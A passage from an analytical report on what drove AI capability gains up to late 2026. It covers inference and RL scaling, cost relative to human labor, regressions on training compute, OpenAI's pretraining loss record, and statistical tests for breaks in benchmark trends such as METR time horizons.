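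Ord also compared how many tokens later OpenAI models needed to reach the same score. On OpenAI's charts, o3 needed about a third as many as o1, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Ord attributes each saving to ten times more RL. OpenAI's training chart supports the tenfold figure for o3, but Ord infers the figure for GPT-5 from the saving itself, so the saving cannot confirm it. Any improvement OpenAI made to the base model or the training method would also have reduced the number of tokens needed.

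### Cost per task compared with a person's

Spending on inference can rise because models are working less efficiently or because they are doing bigger jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that only the first should count as inference scaling. It proposes measuring the cost of the model's work as a share of what a person would charge for the same work.

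Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $3. If its successor completes a ten-hour task for $30, it still costs 3% of what the person would. Progress of that kind could continue without making AI more expensive relative to human labor. If the successor instead needs $60 for a two-hour task, it costs 30% of what the person would, and another tenfold increase in that share would make the model more expensive than the person.

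The charts in that essay use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the affordable kind, with some exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Redwood Research also analyzed METR's test records. For each task, it multiplied the tokens a model used by the price per token, then divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. When a model completed a task close to its time horizon, the typical cost was about 3% of the human cost. That share did not trend upward from one leading model to the next.

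A second calculation capped spending by counting a task only if the model was likely both to complete it and to stay below a fixed fraction of the human cost. Time horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at one thirty-second of the human cost. If higher spending had been driving progress, the tightest cap should have slowed it noticeably.

Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of leading models was rising exponentially. He calculated hourly cost by dividing the budget at which a model's time horizon stopped growing by the horizon itself. That budget had to cover the model's most expensive successes, including some on tasks much longer than the horizon. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks it completed, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to produce a horizon in that range. Redwood Research found that,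 across models, the method overstated typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. Redwood's analysis is more convincing on this point because it measures what individual tasks cost.

The cost analysis has weaknesses of its own. Models may succeed mainly at the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make their work look cheaper than it is. Including failures raised the figures for o1-preview, o1 and o3, though there was still no upward trend. The analysis also measures dollars, so if the price of a token halves while a model uses twice as many for the same work, the cost share stays flat even though inference has doubled. Finally, a flat share makes unsustainable spending an unlikely explanation for the gains, but it doesn't distinguish between better pretraining, more RL and better software tools.

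Ord's finding about longer answers and Redwood Research's finding about costs can both be right, because they used different kinds of test. An exam question stays the same size, so a model that writes 30 times as many tokens to answer it costs 30 times as much for the same work. Ord's finding is good evidence that longer answers produced much of the initial jump when reasoning models arrived. METR's tasks take from minutes to many hours, so models can use more tokens simply because they are finishing longer tasks. Since the initial jump, time horizons have grown without the models' costs rising as a share of what humans would cost for the same tasks.

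A forecaster who treats all the gains from inference as a one-off will therefore predict too sharp a slowdown. When a model costs 3% as much as a person, companies could also increase spending on it about thirtyfold before the two cost the same.

### Regression on known inputs

With enough models, a regression can estimate the effect of several inputs at once. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and fitted this equation:

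ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, used because scores cannot exceed 100%. The period term captures improvements that all developers shared, the developer term captures one company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the model.

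The estimate of b was 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Shared progress between the first and last periods raised scores as much as 7.5 times more compute would. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed about 41 times less compute than one at the 10th.

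Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that it accounts for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Better methods mattered more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold.

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, the top model in the last period. OpenAI has not published its training compute, so the study used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOPs, which looks too high. Ord uses about 10^25 FLOPs for the pretraining behind o3, which had roughly GPT-4's loss. If GPT-4 took about that much and GPT-4.5 took ten times more, GPT-4.5 took about 10^26 FLOPs. For each estimate, the table divides the log-odds gain from Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, to GPT-4.5 by driver, keeping the regression's other results unchanged.

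| Source of the gain | GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOPs | GPT-4.5 at 10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Total (before rounding) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the published version, compute explains more than the whole gain, so GPT-4.5 appears unusually inefficient. With the lower compute figure, compute explains about two-thirds of the gain and the apparent inefficiency almost disappears. An overestimate of compute could therefore have made GPT-4.5 look like a failure of pretraining. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from that outside source and still found that compute dominated, but the exclusion removed many of the leading closed models.

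The study provides little evidence about RL. It left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because no data were available on their inference compute, and its coverage ends just before o3. Adding the ten models back reduced compute's estimated role in frontier progress, though compute remained the largest factor. The result describes the last years of the pretraining era, so it is not a good basis for deciding what drove progress in the rest of 2025.

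Even the effects of compute and better methods are hard to separate. Epoch AI argues that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data. Some improvements also help more in larger training runs, so a company gets their full benefit only by spending more on compute. A regression that adds the effects of compute and methods separately cannot represent this interaction.

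### Where attribution goes wrong

The most common problem is that labs don't disclose how much compute they used. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows dates but not the compute behind each model, so a fall in loss could come from a bigger training run or a better method. Even less is known about RL compute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed a chart in July 2025 suggesting that RL for its Grok 4 model used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord guesses that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not reached that ratio by November 2025. An analyst who has to estimate compute should repeat the calculation with figures ten times higher and ten times lower.

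Companies also change several things at once. Epoch AI found that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more inference arrived within a few months of each other, so industry-wide dates cannot separate their effects. Comparing companies helps more. If two companies adopt a method a year apart and each speeds up when it does, the method is a better explanation than anything that reached both at the same time, such as faster chips. nostalgebraist uses this reasoning to question whether coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, since agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's similar acceleration that year. The argument is suggestive, but it rests on only two companies, and similar accelerations can have different causes.

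Training on another model's output makes the drivers harder to separate. Epoch AI describes how developers use a strong model's written reasoning to train smaller, cheaper ones. The smaller model's training total leaves out the compute used for the strong model, so a regression like the one by Mertens and colleagues would make the smaller model look remarkably efficient.

The same thing can happen between generations. Suppose RL raises a model's score from 127 to 149. The company has that model write millions of worked solutions and adds them to its pretraining text, and its next base model scores 135 before any RL. Someone comparing the two base models would credit pretraining with the 8-point gain, even though the new material came from RL and inference. An outsider cannot correct for this without knowing how much of the pretraining text came from reasoning models, and so will tend to overstate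 pretraining's importance.

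## The return of pretraining gains in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall quickly in early 2026. A forecaster in early 2025 had good reason to expect little more from pretraining, because Caputo had just cited growing evidence that it "may be hitting a wall" and RL offered larger gains for less money. That forecast would have looked right for about a year. Companies kept using RL throughout, so pretraining became a driver of progress again alongside RL.

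### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Pachocki considers loss key to understanding AI progress because predicting text and compressing it are equivalent tasks. A token that the model predicts well takes very little space in a compressed file. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 is equivalent to 1.31 bits per token. A model with a loss of 0.76 would need 1.10 bits per token, so it could store the same code in about a sixth less space.

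According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

Part of the fall in loss in 2026 only returned to a level that an earlier model had already reached. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had in early 2025. The losses below 0.8 came later in 2026.

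Cotra and Denain fitted the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by about 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

The multiple by which the later rate exceeds the early one is much less certain than the change of direction. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A small change in the early rate can produce that range. If the later rate stays at 0.156, an early rate of 0.039 gives a multiple of four and an early rate of 0.016 gives ten. The record also contains fewer than 13 independent measurements if some models share a base model, as the nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3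 suggest.

### Why scaling laws pointed to a slowdown

In the corrected Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about two-thirds as much as the previous one. Even a steady fall in loss would therefore require compute or efficiency to grow faster and faster, yet OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before.

GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much compute the fall would have needed. It used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. If each further tenfold increase lowered the loss by two-thirds as much as the one before, the next would lower it by 0.023 and the one after that by 0.015. Even an endless series of these increases would lower the loss by only 0.068 in total, to about 0.81, and OpenAI has already gone below 0.8.

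The two-thirds ratio comes from other models and other text, so the ratio for OpenAI's code may be higher. But even if each tenfold increase in compute gave four-fifths of the previous one's gain, getting from GPT-4.5 to 0.76 would take more than eight further increases, which no company could have afforded in under two years. Methods that only act like extra compute face the same limit. Either GPT-4.5 gained unusually little from its compute, or OpenAI changed something that moves the whole curve, such as the text it trains on.

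### Measurement problems

A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have hidden some earlier progress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, GPT-4o used another with a larger vocabulary, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the record may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 under the old one, a noticeable improvement on GPT-4 that the uncorrected figures would hide. Correcting for this would show more progress before 2026, but it would not remove the later fall in loss unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

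Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the test. OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so they may have improved more on this test than in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact but does not rule it out.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The models ranked similarly on all three kinds of text. Results on single datasets agreed less consistently, however,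 and OpenAI's record uses a single dataset. None of the 19 models came from OpenAI's unreleased series, so the study does not test Ord's explanation directly.

OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing losses on several kinds of recent text, per character instead of per token.

### Better methods and better data

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. This fits the modest training compute of most 2026 Claude models, which was below 10^26 operations. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better methods. A small final training run can therefore depend on a lot of earlier computation.

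"Algorithmic progress" in this sense covers both better models and better training text. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these methods and collections, including 2019 methods with 2025 text and the reverse. Because the training text varied, they could not fairly compare losses, so they scored the models on ten relatively easy tests instead.

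Six years of better data cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they would cut it by a factor of about 44, or nearly twofold a year. The 2019 dataset contained only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets drew on the whole web and used trained filters to pick out the most useful text.

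The largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what GPT-4 used, and Patel and Han doubt the ratio holds at the frontier. Small models have little room for poor text, so careful selection helps them most. A very large model can absorb almost anything, and a company that filters too strictly would have to train on the same text dozens of times. Patel and Han also think better model design mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory, which experiments with small runs cannot measure.

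Patel and Han's data also stop before the change at OpenAI. Their experiment makes better training text a plausible cause of the 2026 gains, but it provides little evidence about whether such gains can last. Companies cannot keep filtering a fixed supply of web pages forever, and Patel and Han did not test whether model-written text can extend it.

### Why the gains arrived together

Better methods could explain how OpenAI reduced its loss, but not why most of the reduction came within a single year. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it had more chips than its earlier runs had used. On this account,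 OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then trained progressively larger models.

gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which leaves time for one full run or several overlapping ones. gw presents renewed pretraining gains as the default explanation, not an established fact, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

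A delay of this kind can produce a sharp bend even if researchers never speed up. Suppose a company discovers improvements that would lower loss by 0.04 every year but spends two years without training a new base model. Its recorded loss stays flat for those two years and then drops by 0.08 at once. OpenAI's figures resemble this. Its loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, by which time it had reached 0.76. That average is about twice METR's early rate and about a quarter of its later one.

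Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, partly supports this account. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The long pause therefore looks specific to OpenAI. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain a speedup at Anthropic, so if that speedup is real, something else must have contributed.

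One possible cause of the acceleration is AI systems' help with research. Shortly before OpenAI published its record, Davidson (2026) estimated in *Updates from METR report* that additional AI labor had already roughly doubled the speed of AI research. Davidson also attributes some of the recent acceleration to progress becoming easier, as it did with RL. If the rate at which loss falls is proportional to the pace of research, doubling that pace would have raised OpenAI's rate from 0.022 a year to 0.044, far short of 0.156. AI help could still account for much of a smaller acceleration, such as Anthropic's.

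These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms or data | Newer models reach a lower loss with the same training compute |
| Unused compute | New and old models lie on the same curve of loss against compute |
| Delayed research | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up its backlog, and companies that never paused show little or no bend |
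| AI help with research | The fall continues or speeds up at every company whose researchers rely heavily on AI |
| Measurement problems | The bend shrinks on other kinds of text, or with loss per character |

Raschka has asked OpenAI for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. This is the most useful missing evidence, and it would distinguish between the first two explanations almost immediately. Distinguishing between the third and fourth will take longer, because both predict a fast fall in 2026 and differ mainly in what they predict after that.

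### Why capability scores show no matching break

Lower loss should normally make models more capable. Du (2024) reported that pretraining loss predicted performance on 12 test datasets, regardless of model size or the amount of training text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold. Yet two combined measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the METR Capability Index (MCI), show no break in early 2026.

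A METR research note of 5 December 2026 proposed an explanation. Techkoll reports that Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. The proportions in which lower loss and better use of output tokens have contributed to the improvement of OpenAI's models have varied over time. Both indices let models write as much as is useful, so they measure the combined effect.

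Suppose a capability index rises by 12 points a year. In 2025, 11 of those points come from better use of long answers and 1 from a better base model. In 2026, the first source contributes 5 points and the second 7. The main driver has changed, but a forecaster who looked only at the index would see a straight line. One who looked only at loss would expect a sudden jump in capability.

METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports, and this explanation requires gains from longer answers to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. That timing is convenient but possible, since longer answers may have had less left to add after two years of rapid gains, which would have given OpenAI a reason to return to pretraining. Alternatively, the indices may be too noisy to show a break after only nine months. Evaluators could test METR's explanation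 by making old and new models answer with very few tokens. If it is right, scores under that restriction should have risen faster in 2026 than in 2025.

Across the 19 models in Ivanov's study, ECI scores rose by about 6.9 points a year even when the base model's loss stayed the same, with a plausible range of 4.8 to 9.0. That is about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved, which suggests that loss alone can miss much of the progress. The other half came with lower loss, so both kinds of progress were happening at once, at least among models with public weights.

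### Forecasting a driver that can pause

When a driver stops delivering gains, a forecaster needs to know why. If it has reached a physical or mathematical limit, it will probably stay flat. If it has become poor value, gains can return once prices or methods change, and if training runs have failed, gains can return as soon as engineers fix them. OpenAI's pause looks like a mixture of poor value and failed runs. A lab can also pause deliberately. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 over concerns about AI systems improving themselves, so a flat stretch in Anthropic's curve next year would not by itself mean that pretraining had stopped working.

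Forecast dates depend heavily on how the forecaster explains the acceleration. A model with a loss of 0.76 has to improve by 0.07 to reach the middle of the range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities. That takes about five months at the rate since February 2026, about 20 months at the average rate since GPT-4, and more than three years at METR's early rate. The average is the better starting point for someone who accepts gw's account, because it includes both the idle years and the burst that followed. Someone who thinks that AI help or a lasting improvement in methods caused the acceleration should put more weight on the recent rate.

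Gains from RL may not end when gains from pretraining resume, since stronger base models could make further RL more productive. A 2025 forecast with a single "current driver" would have left out both the return of pretraining gains and this interaction. A better forecast would have given each driver its own rate of progress and its own chances of pausing and restarting.

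## Testing whether a shift has changed the trend

Capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. The exact date and size of the change are less certain because they depend on which measure, scale and models the analyst chooses. The analyst also has to fit several rival curves and check which one best predicts scores left out of the fit.

### The scale and the models

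Suppose the time horizon of the best model doubles every year, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16. It gains one hour in the first year and eight in the last, so a chart in hours seems to show acceleration even though the doubling time never changes. On a logarithmic scale the series is a straight line, which would bend only if the doubling time changed. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of time horizons before looking for a break.

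Most analysts count only the models that beat every earlier model on release. This follows the frontier, but a record score is partly luck. If companies release twenty models a year instead of five, the luckiest will probably set a higher record even if the models are no better. A period with many releases also adds more points to the chart, so it has more influence on the fitted line.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up reached the same main conclusions with four versions of the data. The first used record-setting models, the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the third used the best score available on each day. The fourth replaced the sudden steps in that daily series with a gradual rise from one record to the next.

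### How a free breakpoint can fit noise

A breakpoint regression fits two straight lines that meet at a date the analyst does not fix in advance:

y = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − c)

Here y is the score, t is time and c is the date of the break. The score rises at pace b before the break and b + d after it. A computer tries many values of c and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The fitted model can never fit past data worse than a straight line, because it becomes a straight line when d is zero.

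An invented index truly gains 2 points every half-year, but its readings have measurement errors of up to 1 point. The first eight readings are 103, 104, 106, 107, 109, 112, 114 and 117. The best-fitting straight line gains 2 points per reading, and its squared errors add up to 4. The best-fitting broken line gains 1.4 points per reading in the first half and 2.6 in the second, and its squared errors add up to 0.4. Measurement errors alone have made the pace of progress appear to nearly double.

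Analysts guard against this by penalizing a curve for each extra parameter. A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = n × ln(SSE / n) + k × ln(n)

SSE is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of readings and k is the number of parameters. The broken line has two more parameters than the straight one, which adds 4.2 to its BIC. Its smaller errors subtract 18.4, so the BIC strongly favors a break that does not exist. The errors in this example are unusually misleading, with high readings at both ends and low ones in the middle, but a short series has few other readings to offset such a pattern. The BIC also counts the breakpoint as an ordinary parameter, although the computer searched every possible date for the best fit.

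New readings are a better test. Suppose the next two are 118 and 119. The straight line predicted 118 and 120, missing by 0 and 1. The broken line predicted 119.5 and 122.1, missing by 1.5 and 3.1.

Expanding-window validation repeats this test along the whole series. The analyst fits each curve to the earliest readings, measures how well it predicts later ones, then adds one more reading to the fit and starts again. After the last round, the analyst chooses the curve with the smallest average prediction error. Successive rounds share most of their data, so ten rounds provide much less evidence than ten tests on separate data would.

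### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI applied this method to four measures of capability. The first two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with data back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, practice AIME papers and the MathArena collection. The fourth was based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

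It fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Form | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | A straight line or one with a single break, whichever has the lower BIC | A change of pace at one date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
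| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The first fits used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured prediction errors for the next release and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to use the six-month error as the main test, because six months is long enough to count as a forecast but short enough to test with limited data. It then checked whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few scores by repeating the comparison with one model left out each time or, in the daily versions,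 a tenth of the days left out. Epoch AI counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split gave the best predictions for these three, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each one, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve affects long forecasts because two straight lines imply a new constant pace, while an exponential curve implies a pace that keeps rising.

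The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before the first one came out in September 2024. The test is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that a forecaster could have predicted the speedup. The factor of two to three is probably too high an estimate of how much the frontier sped up, because it compares reasoning models with models that companies had largely stopped prioritizing.

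WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning (RL) at such conditions. The second is that the data include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real break could be hard to detect. If the first explanation is right, the speed-up is narrower than it appears from the other three measures. Those measures are also not fully independent of each other, because all three rely heavily on programming or mathematics and include many of the same models.

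### Why the estimated dates differ

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The first reasoning model came out between those dates.

Reasoning models could have caused the acceleration even if the estimated break is in April, because a break can appear early when the analyst requires the two trend lines to meet. Suppose scores rise by 6 points a year until September, then jump by 2.5 points and rise by 12 a year. If the analyst extends the second line backwards, it meets the first in April, five months before the change. A regression that allowed a jump would put the break in September.

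The size of the ECI acceleration is also uncertain because the earlier slope is based on few models, some with imprecise scores. In Epoch AI's table, only four models set a record between March 2022 and April 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4's score is 125.8, with a range from 114.6 to 132.7, and GPT-3.5's range is almost as wide. An error of a few points in either score would noticeably change the earlier slope, and therefore the estimated speed-up.

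None of these dates is close to February 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster without a matching break in capability scores.

### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon at METR in March 2025. On their original tasks, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and tested 14 models again. The doubling time now depended on both the tasks and the first year of data:

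| Models released | Doubling time on the original tasks | Doubling time on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth looks faster from 2024 on both sets of tasks, which suggests a real acceleration. But an analyst who starts the line in 2024 for that reason has chosen the breakpoint by eye. Revising the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth for mostly the same models. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

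By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, using a set with longer and more open-ended tasks. This is just over half the original estimate of seven months, but no shorter than METR's January estimates for models released since 2024. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed again, but it shows no sign of a second acceleration during 2026.

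Most errors in the human completion times hardly affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles these times, including how it treats failed attempts and tasks that no human tester finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line shifts up or down on a logarithmic scale and its slope stays the same.

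An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler also did not vary the set of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. METR's revision in January changed the doubling time by more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

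Individual time horizon estimates are least reliable for the newest models, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered most for leading models in late 2025, so one or two extra successes could change a model's result considerably. In January's revised set, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take.

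METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, METR (2026) examined how much such estimates depend on its methods. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves for success against task length reduced recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%.

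In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so removing them made it steeper, and it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

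Such errors matter less when estimating a trend over several years than when testing for a suspected break among the latest models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between 7 and 12 hours equals less than three months of progress. The full 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than a year of progress.

In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra forecast more because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its new, harder tasks. The two task sets are not directly comparable, but 27 hours is close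 to Cotra's original estimate. Opus 4.6's result was weak evidence for another acceleration because it was a single high score near the limit of the test.

### One speed-up per company

The frontier can also bend because a different company takes the lead. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 put it ahead of its rivals, so for a while its scores were the frontier. Anthropic took the lead after its own speed-up in late 2025. Each company's pace changed only once, when it roughly doubled, and its scores followed a nearly straight line before and after.

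Suppose company A doubles its pace from 6 points a year to 12, and about a year and a half later company B doubles its pace from 7 to 14. The frontier rises at 12 points a year while A leads and at 14 after B overtakes it. Someone who reads about two doublings might expect a pace of 24 or more, which neither company reached.

Using internal information from Anthropic, METR estimated that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI assistance had probably caused much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had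 several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore check the change in trend using the published scores, but they can't check most of the evidence about its cause.

The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart with only public models, with only the Opus family, and with whichever family was largest at the time. The last version switches from Opus to the larger Mythos models. dprkay found that a jump at that switch, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the scores well. METR's evidence rules out a jump alone, but not a jump followed by a steeper slope. This combination implies slower future progress than a 1.9-fold increase in slope would. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models on the chart are other versions of public models. If so, the chart has fewer independent points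 than it seems to.

Fitting a separate line to each company's models avoids mixing the companies' histories, but it leaves even fewer models on each line. A forecast for the whole industry still needs the frontier and a record of which company led at each point.

### Scales whose units rest on assumptions

To find a change of slope, an analyst has to assume that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of those two values cannot create a change of slope, because shifting or stretching the whole scale evenly keeps a straight line straight.

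The S-shaped curve that converts test scores into ability is a more important assumption. With the usual logistic curve, an improvement from 50% to 73% on a test counts as much as one from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores nearly as well but give those two improvements different values, so steady progress on one scale could appear to speed up on the other. A change in the mix of tests could also make progress appear to speed up, if newer tests reward step-by-step reasoning more than older ones did.

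Time horizons are measured in hours, which seem a more natural unit, but multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose at a nearly constant rate elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

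This could create a false acceleration as models pass through the easy range, but growth was faster after they had left it. On METR's revised January estimates, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 174 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 113 days. Correcting for difficulty would therefore make the acceleration larger and probably date it later. These rates use only three models with wide error ranges, so they are better evidence that growth sped up than of how much it did.

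### Tasks with checkable answers

Long records of AI progress mostly come from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This also makes those subjects easy to train on with RL, so performance on tests of them is likely to speed up more than AI abilities in general. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its models' time horizons by collecting machine-learning and cybersecurity problems and training on them.

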